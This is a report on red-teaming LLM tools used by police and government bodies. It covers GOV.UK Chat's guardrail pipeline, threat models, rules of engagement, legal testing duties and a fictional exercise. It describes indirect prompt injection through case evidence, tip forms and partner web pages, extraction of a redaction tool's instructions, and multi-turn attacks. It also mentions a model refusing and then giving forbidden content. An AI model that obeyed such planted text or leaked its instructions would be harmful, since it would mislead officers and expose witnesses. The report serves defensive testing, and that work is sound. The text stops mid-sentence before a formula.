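# Red-team testing of language-model tools used by police and government

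## Police and government language-model tools, and what red teaming them means

Red teaming is authorised adversarial testing, in which people look for ways to make a system fail or cause harm so that its owner can fix the weaknesses before someone else finds them. This report covers tools that police forces and public bodies run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. These tools answer the public's questions, draft reports and witness statements, summarise case files and search records.

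England and Wales have an unusually detailed count of the AI tools in their criminal justice system. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) draws on published material and 16 interviews, and lists 58 tools in use, on trial or at an experimental stage. The count includes anything that learns from data, such as face recognition and crime forecasting. About 15 of the tools (26%) generate text or other content. Most of these are for the early stages of a case; 13 have a use in investigation, one at the charging decision, one at trial and none at sentencing. Of all 58 tools, outside companies supplied 57%, and a third were in live use.

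Some of the people the researchers approached refused or never replied, so many forces are missing from the map. The project later counted 70 tools, 27 of them live and about 34 on trial, according to Northumbria University, which leads the work. Statewatch, a civil-liberties organisation, reports 27 live, 27 trialled and more than a dozen in experimental or unknown use from the same mapping, probably because it classifies pilots differently. The Home Office, in its factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), promises a public registry of the AI that forces deploy. It expects the disclosure rules to follow the exemptions in freedom-of-information law, so gaps may well remain.

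### Five kinds of tool

The most visible kind of tool is the public enquiry chatbot. Two forces in the south of England, Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary, began a trial of one named Bobbi in November 2025 to answer non-emergency questions. Its supplier, Salesforce, says it answers from 91 approved articles.

Draft One, made by the American police supplier Axon, drafts reports for officers. The officer selects a body-camera recording, the software transcribes the audio, and an LLM turns the transcript into a first-person narrative in the usual form of a police report. The officer can edit the narrative before swearing that it is true. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) describes the product this way, as it stood that year. Stanley writes for the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposes this use.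 In this design, the model works only from the transcript, which can include the words of anyone near the microphone.

Case-file summarisers condense the statements, exhibits and logs of an investigation. The Home Office has paid for a trial of one through a police science fund, without naming the product. It has also put "case file assistants" among the first-year priorities of PoliceAI, a national centre for AI in policing that began to assemble in April 2026. PoliceAI's list also includes Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant that drafts, summarises and searches across the emails and documents its user has permission to open.

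An agent is a system in which a model also chooses and carries out actions through software tools, such as opening a record, sending a message or routing a call. In San Diego, people who ring the police department's non-emergency line speak to an AI agent that helps to sort the calls, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which obtained the contract. The county sheriff has a similar "voice AI agent" on a line that takes up to 400,000 non-emergency calls a year, Government Technology reported, while people still answer the emergency line. Sorting a call is a small action, but it means that what the caller says determines where the call goes. Suppliers also use the word "agent" for systems that do less. Bobbi runs on a Salesforce product named Agentforce, but the company says it cannot yet file a report or dispatch an officer.

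The five kinds of tool may be built on similar models. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) expect most police tools to use general commercial models with little further training for police work. If so, the tools differ mainly in what text reaches the model, who wrote that text, and what happens to the output.

### One question, step by step

Many of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches relevant documents and the model answers from them. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for official guidance, is a well-documented example. The Government Digital Service, which built it, published a transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, in October 2025 and an engineering account, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, in 2026.

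The website holds over 700,000 pages. Before anyone asks a question, the team removes the types of document likely to contain personal data and splits the remaining 100,000 or so pages into roughly 700,000 passages. A second, smaller model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A user might then ask how to apply for a UTR, the reference number that identifies a taxpayer.

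1. **Input check.** Ordinary code searches the question for patterns such as phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one. An LLM then judges whether the user is trying to make the system break its rules and returns a pass or a fail, according to Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, part of the project's technical documentation. Another LLM call works as a router: a greeting gets one kind of response, a request for personal advice another, and the tax question goes on to the search.
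2. **Retrieval.** The system converts the question into numbers in the same way and finds the passages closest to it. It then reorders them, with weights that favour current and relevant types of document.
3. **Assembly of the prompt.** The software joins the developers' standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the question into one input. It wraps each passage in labels that give the page's description and the headings above the passage.
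4. **Generation.** The model writes an answer. Its instructions tell it to rely only on the GOV.UK material and to cite the pages, and to offer a partial answer where the guidance does not cover the whole question.
5. **Output check.** Another LLM call compares the draft with a set of rules, on personal data, illegal advice and political rhetoric among other things, and reports which rules the draft broke. The user sees the answer only if it passes.
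6. **Logging.** The system stores the question, the answer and the details of each model response for 12 months, and authorised staff can read them.

The checks in steps 1 and 5 are guardrails, which run outside the main model's answer step and block or alter an input or an output. Most guardrails in GOV.UK Chat are calls to a language model, so one question can pass through a language model four times. Each time, the model processes text that the user wrote or influenced. Only the pattern search for personal data is fixed code, which behaves the same way every time.

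RAG makes invented answers less likely but does not rule them out. Calder and colleagues explain that the search may miss the right document, or the model may answer incorrectly even when given the right document. Both errors can happen without anyone causing them on purpose.

### Why text can take control

Deliberate attacks exploit the third step. In a well-written database application, the programmer sends the command and the customer's name through separate channels, and the database never executes the name, whatever it contains. An LLM receives the developers' rules, the retrieved passages and the user's question through a single channel, as one sequence of tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and it computes each new one from everything before it.

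Developers label where each passage begins, and training teaches models to give the developers' rules more weight than other text. But this preference is a learned tendency. No component inside the model checks who wrote a sentence before it affects the output, so an instruction in a retrieved document can influence the model much as one from the developers does.

A jailbreak is user input meant to make a model produce what its rules forbid. Prompt injection is text that a system treats as an instruction even though its source has no authority to give one. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives in a document, web page, recording or tool result. People in the field use both terms more loosely. The Government Digital Service counts it as jailbreaking whenever a user gets a tool to produce output outside its intended use. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa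 and colleagues, 2025) treats jailbreaking and prompt injection as two techniques within one family of attacks, and a single hostile message can easily be both.

For a public body, the most important distinction is between direct and indirect attacks, because they harm different people. In a post on jailbreaking, Government Digital Service (2024) conceded that no LLM is immune but said ordinary users need not worry, since only people who try to force harmful responses receive them. That is a fair point about jailbreaks, but indirect injection can expose users who have done nothing wrong. Purpura and colleagues describe attackers who place hostile material in a source that the system will later search. An officer whose innocent question retrieves that material may notice nothing odd.

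GOV.UK Chat has little exposure to prompt injection through retrieved text, because it retrieves only pages the government has published. A case-file summariser is far more exposed, because much of what it reads is untrusted content, meaning material that someone outside the organisation could have written or altered. A successful injection can do more harm in an agent, because the agent may change a record or send a message, whereas a chatbot would only produce a bad paragraph.

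### How red teaming differs from other tests

The term "red teaming" comes from military exercises. In Cold War war games, American planners had a red team think and fight as the Soviet Union would, against a blue team that played the American side. By the 1970s, the US armed forces were sending "tiger teams" to break into their own computers, and companies later hired red teams to imitate a particular kind of intruder. AI developers use the term more broadly, for anything from an afternoon of typing hostile prompts to software that writes thousands of attacks.

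A supplier who says that a product "has been tested" could mean any of several tests other than red teaming. For a tool that summarises witness statements, an accuracy test compares summaries of a sample of ordinary statements with the originals. Benchmark testing runs the model on a fixed set of tasks with an agreed marking scheme, so that buyers can compare it with rival models. A bias audit checks whether errors affect some groups more than others. One reason to check, according to Stanley, is that speech-recognition software transcribes African American Vernacular English much less accurately, and errors in a transcript carry over into the summary. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into the system through its software, network or accounts, for instance to steal the statements.

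The red team might submit a statement that contains text addressed to the model and check whether the summary changes in the writer's favour. It may do this without attacking the network. A tool with sound software, secure accounts and good summaries of honest statements could still fail this test.

Accuracy tests and red teaming also measure different things. An accuracy test uses typical cases to estimate how often the tool goes wrong in normal use. Red teamers look for the worst cases they can construct, so a failure in half of their attempts does not imply that half of all users will encounter one. A high accuracy score is little evidence of how the tool handles hostile documents if the test sample contained none.

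In practice the tests overlap. The GOV.UK Chat team's record lists automated accuracy scoring, manual review and red teaming separately, and its red teaming covers edge cases as well as attacks. Yet some of the jailbreak testing was part of the IT Health Check, the British public sector's standard security test, which is otherwise close to a penetration test. In policing, according to the Home Office, PoliceAI will test and benchmark models, but cyber-security assessments will remain with the Police Digital Service. Prompt injection is a security attack on the model's behaviour, so it could fall to either organisation, and it might go untested if each assumes that the other has dealt with it.

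Taka and colleagues found that even ordinary evaluation of generative tools is rare in policing, with one trial in Hertfordshire as the exception. They suggest that one reason is the lack of agreement on what counts as a right answer, such as a good summary of a witness statement. The national police chiefs' body and the Home Office held a workshop on the subject in November 2025. PROBabLE Futures' *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* records that they and the academic project behind the workshop defined evaluation as assurance that an LLM is fit for purpose. That is a sensible aim, but a tool could meet it without anyone having tested it by attacking it.

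### What is different about the public sector

People can't switch police forces the way a bank's customers can change banks if they dislike its chatbot. Each of the 43 territorial forces of England and Wales covers its own area, so a burglary victim in Essex cannot take the case to a force with a better-tested tool. Individual chief officers decide when and how to use AI, so the quality of testing may depend on where someone lives. The BBC's *Police trial AI chatbot for non-emergency calls* reported that Bobbi operates alongside phone lines and front counters, so people can contact the police without using it. A suspect has no comparable way to opt out of a model that summarises the case file.

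Errors can also affect the outcome of a case. Calder and colleagues consider what happens if an LLM adds a detail to a witness statement. In a weak case, the addition may tip the decision towards an unjustified charge. The defence in a strong case may use the addition to discredit a truthful witness, causing a sound prosecution to collapse. In magistrates' courts, which conclude over 90% of criminal cases, the same people rule on admissibility and then decide guilt, so a faulty statement may influence them even after they have excluded it.

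The usual safeguard is for an officer to check the output, but the study behind the 70-tool count found that this check often exists in name only. The study also warns that people may stop checking as a tool approaches perfect accuracy, and that tools linked in sequence can pass errors along, as when one transcribes an interview and the next summarises the transcript. A red team therefore has reason to test the officer and the software together, because the failures that matter are those that get past both.

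Police chatbots can also collect sensitive records. GOV.UK Chat can reject a question that contains a phone number, but a police chatbot can hardly turn away a frightened caller for including one. Essex Police (2026), in the privacy notice for its own version of Bobbi, expects that people may volunteer information about their health, safeguarding concerns or criminal offences. The force keeps a chat for 12 months if the tool gave only advice, and for seven years if a human operator took over. Anyone who tricks such a system into revealing what it holds obtains far more damaging information than a shopping history.

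The last difference matters most for prompt injection. An outsider usually has to get hostile text past a company's defences, or at least persuade an employee to open it, before it reaches the company's internal model. Police officers collect text from outsiders as part of their job. They seize phones full of messages, take statements and record what people say near a body camera. Opponents in a civil case against a public body also routinely send it documents. Some of these people have a strong interest in how the file reads, and they can add text to it without bypassing any security control.

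## Deciding what a red-team exercise will test

A red team could attack almost anything about a police tool, from its search index to the officer who reads its output, so someone has to decide beforehand which parts the team will attack and which results will count as failures. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a free guide from a non-profit software-security foundation, recommends setting the objectives, learning how the system works and listing the threats before writing the attacks. A team that skips these steps is likely to collect many odd replies without agreeing on which of them matter.

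### The system, its version and its assets

The exercise should test the tool as people will use it, because the same model can behave differently when its standing instructions, documents, guardrails or access rights change. OWASP advises testers to match the live tool's model version, instructions, permissions and settings. Testers should also send their attacks through the tool's normal interface, so that they face the same filters as a real attacker.

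The version of the tool being tested has to stay fixed during the exercise. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification*, guidance from the professional body for police in England and Wales, tells forces to lock a tool before each round of testing in real operations, since it could otherwise change in unpredictable ways. Developers can keep improving a separate copy and test that one next.

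Locking is harder when a supplier hosts the model and updates it on its own schedule. The force can at least record the version, settings and date of every test, and ask for notice of changes. Calder and colleagues give a legal reason for keeping such records. If the defence challenges a statement that a tool helped to write, and nobody noted the version, the force may be unable to reproduce the result, and the supplier may have stopped trading by then.

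The team then lists the assets that need protection. The most obvious is confidential data, such as witnesses' addresses, informants' names and stored chats. The wording of statements and the order of events in a summary matter as much, because people base decisions on them. Staff time is also an asset, since many false reports could use it up.

Leaking a tool's standing instructions can help an attacker, even though they look less valuable. In one of Calder and colleagues' examples, someone extracts the instructions of a document-redaction tool and learns which categories of information it removes. A second attack changes those categories, so a name that the tool should have hidden stays visible.

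### Attackers and their channels

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack, what they can reach, what they want and what harm would follow. Five kinds of attacker make a reasonable starting list for a police tool:

- A **curious citizen** has the public chat box and a free evening, and usually wants an amusing screenshot. The harm is mostly embarrassment, although someone with worse motives can copy a published trick.
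- A **suspect** may want to learn who reported a crime or to make the case file read better, and may already have messages or recorded words in it.
- A **hostile insider** has a login and knows how carefully colleagues check the output. This person might look up a former partner or alter a record.
- An **organised group** can pay for skill, run many accounts and recruit an insider.
- A **foreign state** can do all of this and also attack the supplier, and it may prefer to stay unnoticed for years.

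Attackers with more skill do not necessarily have more access. A suspect who knows little about computers may be able to put text straight into a case file, while a skilled foreign team may have no way to do so. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, draw on earlier research to argue that most AI experts fail to consider insiders, and that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. If they are right, a police force with a small budget should begin by testing simple attacks by people with good access.

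The table sets out the main channels through which text can reach a police tool. No single tool is likely to have them all.

| Channel | Who controls the text | What the tool can do after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat box | Any member of the public, or an officer with a login | Answer, refuse, or pass the conversation to a human operator |
| Crime-report or tip form | Whoever submits it, perhaps anonymously | Summarise the report, suggest a priority, send it to a team |
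| Uploaded evidence | Whoever wrote the messages or documents, and whoever uploads them | Summarise it, add it to a search index, copy details into a case summary |
| Recorded speech | Anyone near the microphone | Transcribe it, draft a statement or police report |
| Retrieved web page | The site's owner, and anyone who can post or edit there | Repeat its content as an answer, perhaps with a link |
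| Internal record | Staff with editing rights, though they often copy outsiders' words | Answer an officer's question; an agent may also update a record or send a message |

Even internal records, which look like the safest channel, can include anonymous tips. A tip may be in a record, under a force reference number, the day after it arrives. A tool that treats internal records as trustworthy will then treat the tip as trustworthy too.

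OWASP suggests testing this route by submitting the hostile text the way an attacker would and letting the real software process it. Pasting the text straight into the prompt would miss faults along the route. The testers confirm that a search finds the text before they check whether the model obeys it, so if nothing goes wrong, they know whether the model resisted the instruction or never received it. They can also forge a document's author, date or source to see whether the tool gives the document more weight.

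The last column largely determines how much harm an attack can do, and agents can do the most. For agents, OWASP recommends that the team bypass the model and send forged commands directly to the software that controls access. If the only restriction is a line in the model's instructions, nothing enforces it once an injection succeeds.

### Harms that count as failure

Calder and colleagues offer the most detailed list of what can go wrong in a criminal case. They identify 17 risks across 15 police tasks that an LLM could perform, and give 42 examples of how these risks could affect a case in England and Wales. Only one of the risks is deliberate attack through prompts. The others include omissions, outdated guidance, mistranslated dialect and lost version records. The list is still useful to a red team because an attacker may try to cause the same errors on purpose.

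In Hertfordshire's trial of a tool that wrote witness statements from interviews, one statement gave a woman's height and hair colour, although nobody in the interview had described her. A red team could define this failure precisely as a statement containing a physical description that is absent from the transcript. Two testers could apply that rule and usually agree, but they would probably disagree on half the cases if the rule were "the statement is misleading".

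Safeguards can also cause failures. Calder and colleagues warn that a safeguard against offensive language may remove swearing from a witness's account, even though the exact words could help prove an assault or show what a suspect said on arrest. The definitions should therefore include damage done by safeguards, as well as over-refusal, in which a tool rejects a legitimate request because a safeguard is too broad.

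Some harms occur long after the tool has produced its output. According to court statistics cited by Calder and colleagues, 73% of cases in magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court end in a guilty plea. With no trial to test the evidence, a judge may pass sentence partly on a case summary that contains an invented detail. A red team cannot follow a summary through to sentencing, so it needs to test for something it can observe during the exercise, such as whether the summary describes a weapon that no witness mentioned.

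The tool's owners should also decide how much harm is acceptable before disappointing results tempt them to lower the standard. Under OWASP's rule, a test fails if the owner cannot accept the severity of the harm, given how likely the attack is. OWASP adds that a high-impact outcome matters even if testers rarely see it, so the success rate alone cannot determine whether the test passes.

### Rules of engagement

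Rules of engagement set out a test's agreed targets, permitted methods, data, hours, contacts and conditions for stopping. They begin with written authority. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence in the United Kingdom, so testers need permission from someone entitled to give it. A police force can permit attacks on its own accounts and documents, but not on a supplier's servers or other customers' data stored there.

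The supplier's consent to testing therefore belongs in the contract, ideally before the force buys the tool. Without it, the supplier may treat hostile prompts as a breach of its terms and suspend the force's account. Majumdar and colleagues recommend legal protection for testers who follow agreed rules in good faith. Surrey Police and Sussex Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) assumes that outside companies will build most of the AI the two forces use. It still leaves final responsibility for the outputs with the forces, so a force that cannot get permission to test a product remains responsible for that product's outputs.

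Choosing test data is more difficult. The College of Policing requires forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much testing it has already had. But data protection law applies to personal data used in tests, as Surrey Police and Sussex Police point out. Their policy requires a data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned) and permits sensitive data only if strictly necessary.

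Testers have good reason to use real cases when measuring accuracy, because invented statements are rarely as muddled as genuine ones, but most attacks can be tested without them. For example, a tester can create a fictional witness with a unique address and search every output for it. If the address appears where it shouldn't, the tool has leaked it, but no real witness is at risk.

To isolate the test, teams usually use a copy of the tool with the same settings and no connection to real records, dispatch systems or outgoing email. A copy may not reproduce mistakes in the live system's access rights, so the team may also need to run a few checks on the live system, using dummy accounts that cannot change anything. Surrey Police and Sussex Police require a tested way to halt an AI system's work immediately, and they can try it during an exercise. The rules should name the person who can stop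 the test and the events that would require stopping it, such as a real person's details appearing.

The testers need protection as well. Majumdar and colleagues cite evidence that exposure to harmful content and regularly thinking like an attacker can cause psychological harm. Testing a police chatbot may mean writing messages about rape, child abuse or suicide for days. Sensible rules let people decline a subject, limit the time they spend on it and give them someone to talk to.

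### What police guidance says about red teaming

The College of Policing describes red teaming as an adversarial approach to penetration testing. Its example is a team that imitates a hacker trying to break in and reach sensitive information. A force can use its own security staff or hire an independent team accredited under CHECK. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, uses this scheme to approve companies that test public-sector systems.

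The guidance recommends looking for faults in the AI, though it says these are difficult to assess fully because the model is a "black box". It also recommends testing how the whole organisation responds to an attack. For a chatbot, that could mean checking whether anyone notices a run of strange conversations, whether they know whom to call, and how the public reaches the police once someone switches the tool off.

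The hacker example is a poor fit for prompt injection, however, because prompt injection needs no break-in. A security company hired for a standard test may never try it. The College of Policing covers generative AI separately, and recommends checking for hateful, sexual or violent output and comparing the tool with a person doing the same task. Both kinds of test could miss a witness statement that contains a prompt injection. A force that wants to test for this should write it into the contract and ask whether the testers have worked with language models, since CHECK accreditation is for penetration testing.

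### Legal duties to test

American federal agencies have an explicit duty to test some AI before they use it, under memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to apply a set of minimum practices to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

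Testing before launch is one of these practices, and the plans must reflect the results the agency expects in real-world use. An agency that cannot see the model or its code must still test it, for example by querying the service and observing its output. OMB lists deliberate manipulation among the causes of AI risk but does not mention red teaming, so an agency could probably meet the requirement with an ordinary accuracy test.

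The duty also has large gaps. It does not bind city or state police. OMB presumes that certain law-enforcement uses are high-impact, including identifying suspects and forecasting crime. Answering enquiries and drafting reports are not among them, so tools for those tasks fall under the duty only if they meet the general definition of high-impact. Small pilots are exempt under certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

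FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which run much of federal law enforcement, neither replied nor published updated inventories. They may still have done the tests, but the public cannot check. The Department of Energy relabeled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements.

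The relevant duty in the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act, has not yet taken effect. It sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. The law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, lists it among the provisions that the Commission proposed to postpone. The final amendment covers high-risk systems in law enforcement and came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original deadline was six days later, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for these systems as 2 December 2027.

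The European Parliament and Council explain in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were running late. Even after 2027, the duty will apply only to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which may well exclude a chatbot that gives general police advice.

Neither law applies to police forces in England and Wales, where the pressure to red-team comes from guidance and local policy. Surrey Police and Sussex Police list red-team testing among the security measures for AI projects, "to explore possible attack patterns". The entry sets no frequency or scope, so whoever plans the exercise makes most of the choices.

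### How wide the scope should be

Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teaming looks for flaws in the model and neglects the surrounding system and the people who use it. They propose testing the model and also examining the system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the earliest stage, the red team would ask whether the job needs AI at all. That question would be useful to a police force about to buy a chatbot, and testing the model with hostile prompts would not raise it.

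Search tools show why the criticism is persuasive. Suppose an officer without clearance asks a question, and the search software retrieves an informant's file, but the model declines to use it. A test of the answers alone would record a success. OWASP counts this as a failure, because the software should not have retrieved the file for that officer. It warns that testing with prompts alone will miss many such faults.

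However, Majumdar and colleagues rely on the history of red teaming, systems theory and earlier studies, and do not compare a broad exercise with a narrow one. They acknowledge that methods from cyber security may not transfer to AI. Their plan also depends on organisational changes and on software tools that still need development.

A narrow test takes less work and is easier to repeat. A broad test that covers six channels, five attackers and six harms has 180 combinations. If the team writes ten versions of each attack and tries each version ten times, it needs 18,000 attempts, and that doesn't include observing officers as they use the tool. A team can also repeat a narrow test next month by running the same attack on a locked version of the tool, but an officer who has been through one exercise will be more suspicious in the next.

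Responsibility for fixing technical faults is also clearer. A supplier can repair a faulty filter, and the force's IT department can correct access rights. But a finding that officers trust summaries too readily could be a matter for training, supervision or procurement, and may end up with no one responsible for it.

The best compromise is probably to define a broad threat model and then test a few complete paths through it. One path might run from a tip form, through the model, to the call handler who reads the summary, so even a small exercise would include both the software and the person. OWASP tells testers to report any category of threat they left out, and treats such gaps as findings. Reporting them makes it harder for a chief officer to take a narrow result as a verdict on the whole tool.

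### A worked example: Ask Marlshire

Marlshire Police and its enquiry chatbot, Ask Marlshire, are fictional. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer non-emergency questions on the force's website. It searches 300 pages that the force has approved and 40 pages from partners, including the council and a victims' charity. The software makes a new copy of the partner pages each night.

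The tool can take two actions: open a crime-report form partly filled in from the conversation, and transfer the user to a human operator, who sees a short summary the model has written. It cannot search crime records, but it stores chats for 12 months. The force has locked release 1.4 for the exercise, and the supplier has agreed to this in writing.

Marlshire's threat model includes four attackers. A curious citizen has only the chat box. A suspect might use it to find out whether anyone has reported him, or to make a false report against a witness. An organised group could overwhelm the operators with invented emergencies, or alter the charity's page so that victims receive a fraudster's phone number. A hostile employee could edit an approved page. The model leaves out a foreign state that attacks the supplier, because the force could neither stage such an attack nor repair the damage.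 The force records this omission in the plan.

The force defines six failures. It puts missed emergencies first, partly because forces such as Surrey Police and Sussex Police have a policy that a public chatbot should recognise signs that a user is in danger.

| Failure | What the testers must observe |
|---|---|
| Missed emergency | The user describes immediate danger, and the first reply does not tell them to call 999, the emergency number |
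| Wrong advice | The reply contradicts an approved page on a legal duty, a deadline or a procedure |
| Disclosure | A reply or an operator's summary contains an invented personal detail that testers planted in another user's chat |
| Planted instruction | Text that testers add to a copy of a partner's page puts an unapproved link or phone number into a reply |
| False handover | The operator's summary omits a threat that the user reported, or adds an allegation that the user did not make |
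| Over-refusal | The chatbot refuses a legitimate question, such as one from a victim who quotes an abusive message |

The exercise does not test whether the tool will write a rude poem about the chief constable. If it does write one, testers note it but do not count it as a failure. OWASP similarly advises teams to set aside attacks whose risk the owner would accept, and to keep them in case the owner's view changes.

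The exercise lasts two weeks and uses an isolated copy of the tool with invented conversations. On the last two days, four operators read the chatbot's summaries and decide what to do about each one. They know an exercise is under way, but not which conversations contain an attack. Marlshire's head of information security can halt the work at any time, and the team must stop immediately if a test message reaches the live queue or a real person's details appear.

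## Running the tests and counting the results

Marlshire Police, the fictional force with the enquiry chatbot, has a locked copy of the tool, a list of attackers and six definitions of failure, but no tests yet. Every test needs an attempt, which is something specific a tester does to the tool, and a rule for deciding whether the attempt caused a failure.

### Attempts and rules

In Marlshire's exercise, an attempt is one conversation, from a fresh session to a stopping point that the team chose beforehand. Several attempts can follow the same scenario, a written plan that gives the user's story and aim and any material the testers have planted. Repeating a scenario is worthwhile because LLM output is usually partly random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time.

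Testers should write the rule for counting failures before they read any replies, because borderline replies are common. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Some had seen a model refuse a request and then supply the forbidden content in the same reply. Others were unsure whether to count dangerous-sounding instructions that would not work. A police team can settle such cases in advance, for example by counting a disclosure wherever it appears in the reply.

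Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were doctoral students, so the study may not describe how commercial testers work. Still, none of the interviewees had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, and a police force can easily involve such experts. For example, a call handler knows which vague phrases can signal danger at home, and could help write the rule for what counts as a missed emergency.

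The attempts need checking too, because a tool that answers a harmless question hasn't failed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's policy on political activities clearly did so. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in that category. In Marlshire's exercise, a question about how to complain about an officer would likewise be harmless and shouldn't count as an attack.

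### From the first check to a confirmed finding

The team starts with ordinary questions to check that the tool works. If Ask Marlshire's search index is empty, no planted instruction can reach the model, and the testers could mistake a broken tool for a secure one. They also run each scenario once without its hostile part. If the chatbot still misstates a deadline, they have found an accuracy error that occurs without an attack.

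People then explore the tool by hand. OpenAI recruits outside specialists for this stage, as Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. The company gives them open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks, and specific subjects and threat models when it wants more structured results. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice, a problem few people would have put on a checklist. The paper is the company's account of its own practice, and it doesn't estimate how many problems the testers miss.

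Marlshire's explorers are a security tester, a call handler and a volunteer from the victims' charity. After three days they have dozens of odd transcripts, which they sort by what seems to cause each failure. Fifteen transcripts in which the chatbot follows instructions on a partner's page may all show the same weakness. Without sorting, a team can end up with a long list that covers few distinct weaknesses. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed someone who had used a published collection of more than 100 harmful actions and found that most were rewordings of the same few.

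Software can now produce variations on each class. Purpura and colleagues describe a common design in which one model writes an attack, the target replies, a second model judges the reply, and the first model uses that judgment to revise the attack. OpenAI used a simpler method for its image generator DALL-E 3. It had GPT-4 write more prompts like those from its human testers, then used GPT-4 again to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one. A set like this is easy to rerun after every change to the product.

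Longer conversations need their own tests. Only three of the 22 interviewees had tested attacks that unfold over several messages. Purpura and colleagues warn that filters may miss such attacks, because the attacker can hide the purpose by spreading it across messages that each look innocent. The chatbot can also fail in a long conversation without an attacker. Someone might mention a threat from a neighbour, then ask about opening hours and a lost wallet, and the chatbot's summary for the operator might leave out the threat.

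The team selects 40 scenarios from all this, runs each five times and grades the 200 conversations. A second tester then tries to reproduce every failure in a new session, working only from the log. Five tries will almost certainly reproduce an attack that works 60% of the time, but they have a 59% chance of missing one that works 10% of the time. Before dropping a finding, the team should therefore make more attempts and look for a condition that the first tester forgot to record.

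### What people and software each do better

People are better than software at noticing a problem that nobody has defined, and they understand the setting. The charity volunteer knows what a frightened person might ask at two in the morning. Purpura and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which people also greatly outperformed software at attacks over several messages. That result comes from older models, so it may no longer hold.

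Human testers are expensive and get tired. Large groups of paid volunteers tend to fall back on the same template and change a word or two. Software can run thousands of variations overnight and repeat each one exactly, but someone then has to judge all the results. One interviewee helped run a competition that produced over two million conversations, far more than anyone could hire people to read.

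Automated attacks can also come to exploit the mistakes of the model that grades them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tracked several automated methods as they revised their attacks. Human readers judged the replies to later attacks no more harmful than the replies to earlier ones. A rising score may therefore mean only that the attacks are producing replies the grader misjudges.

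Testers who work without the supplier's consent can also lose access partway through a test. OpenAI cut one interviewee's laboratory off from its models in the middle of a safety study.

It probably makes sense for people to look for new kinds of failure and judge doubtful replies, and for software to vary and repeat the tests that exposed those failures.

### What the log must hold

A log entry should let a stranger repeat the attempt and see where it went wrong. For each attempt, Marlshire records:

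- the release of the tool, the version of the model and the time;
- the settings, including the standing instructions and the one that controls how random the replies are;
- every message in the conversation, including those before the failure;
- the passages that the search retrieved, with their sources;
- every tool call, with the data that the model sent and the result that came back;
- what each guardrail decided;
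- the grade, the rule behind it, and who or what applied the rule.

The retrieved passages are most useful in tests of indirect injection, because testers can use them to check whether a planted instruction reached the model. For the operator handover, testers most need the tool calls, since the chatbot's reply to the user can differ from what it sends the operator.

OpenAI asks its testers to record the exchange, the type of problem, a risk level and their reasons for choosing it. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that these records will have to include more as conversations lengthen and models call other systems. Missing detail is hard to recover later. When Chouldechova and colleagues wanted to re-examine published success rates, they had to run new experiments because the existing logs did not contain enough information.

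A complete log contains working attacks, possibly on a tool already in public use, so the force should restrict access to the log.

### Who grades the replies

Ordinary code can detect some failures, so nobody has to judge them. Marlshire's testers planted an invented address and an unapproved phone number, and a program can search every reply for both. Exact searches miss variations, such as a number written out in words, but they are consistent. A false handover is harder to detect because someone has to compare the summary with the whole conversation.

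For the harder cases, teams can grade replies with a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, a general LLM with written marking instructions, or human reviewers. Any of these graders can mark an acceptable reply as a failure (a false positive) or pass a real failure (a false negative).

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested one classifier and three general models as automated graders, comparing their verdicts with human ones on 596 replies. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged were harmless. The general models raised fewer false alarms but missed far more harmful replies. The best caught 65% and the worst 6%. These models were small and free, and Gao used a single set of marking instructions without tuning it, so a larger model may well do better. When Gao added harmless text around an unchanged harmful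 reply, each general model reversed at least 57% of its correct verdicts, compared with 3% for the classifier.

False positives do more damage when real failures are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the rate that a grader will report, on average:

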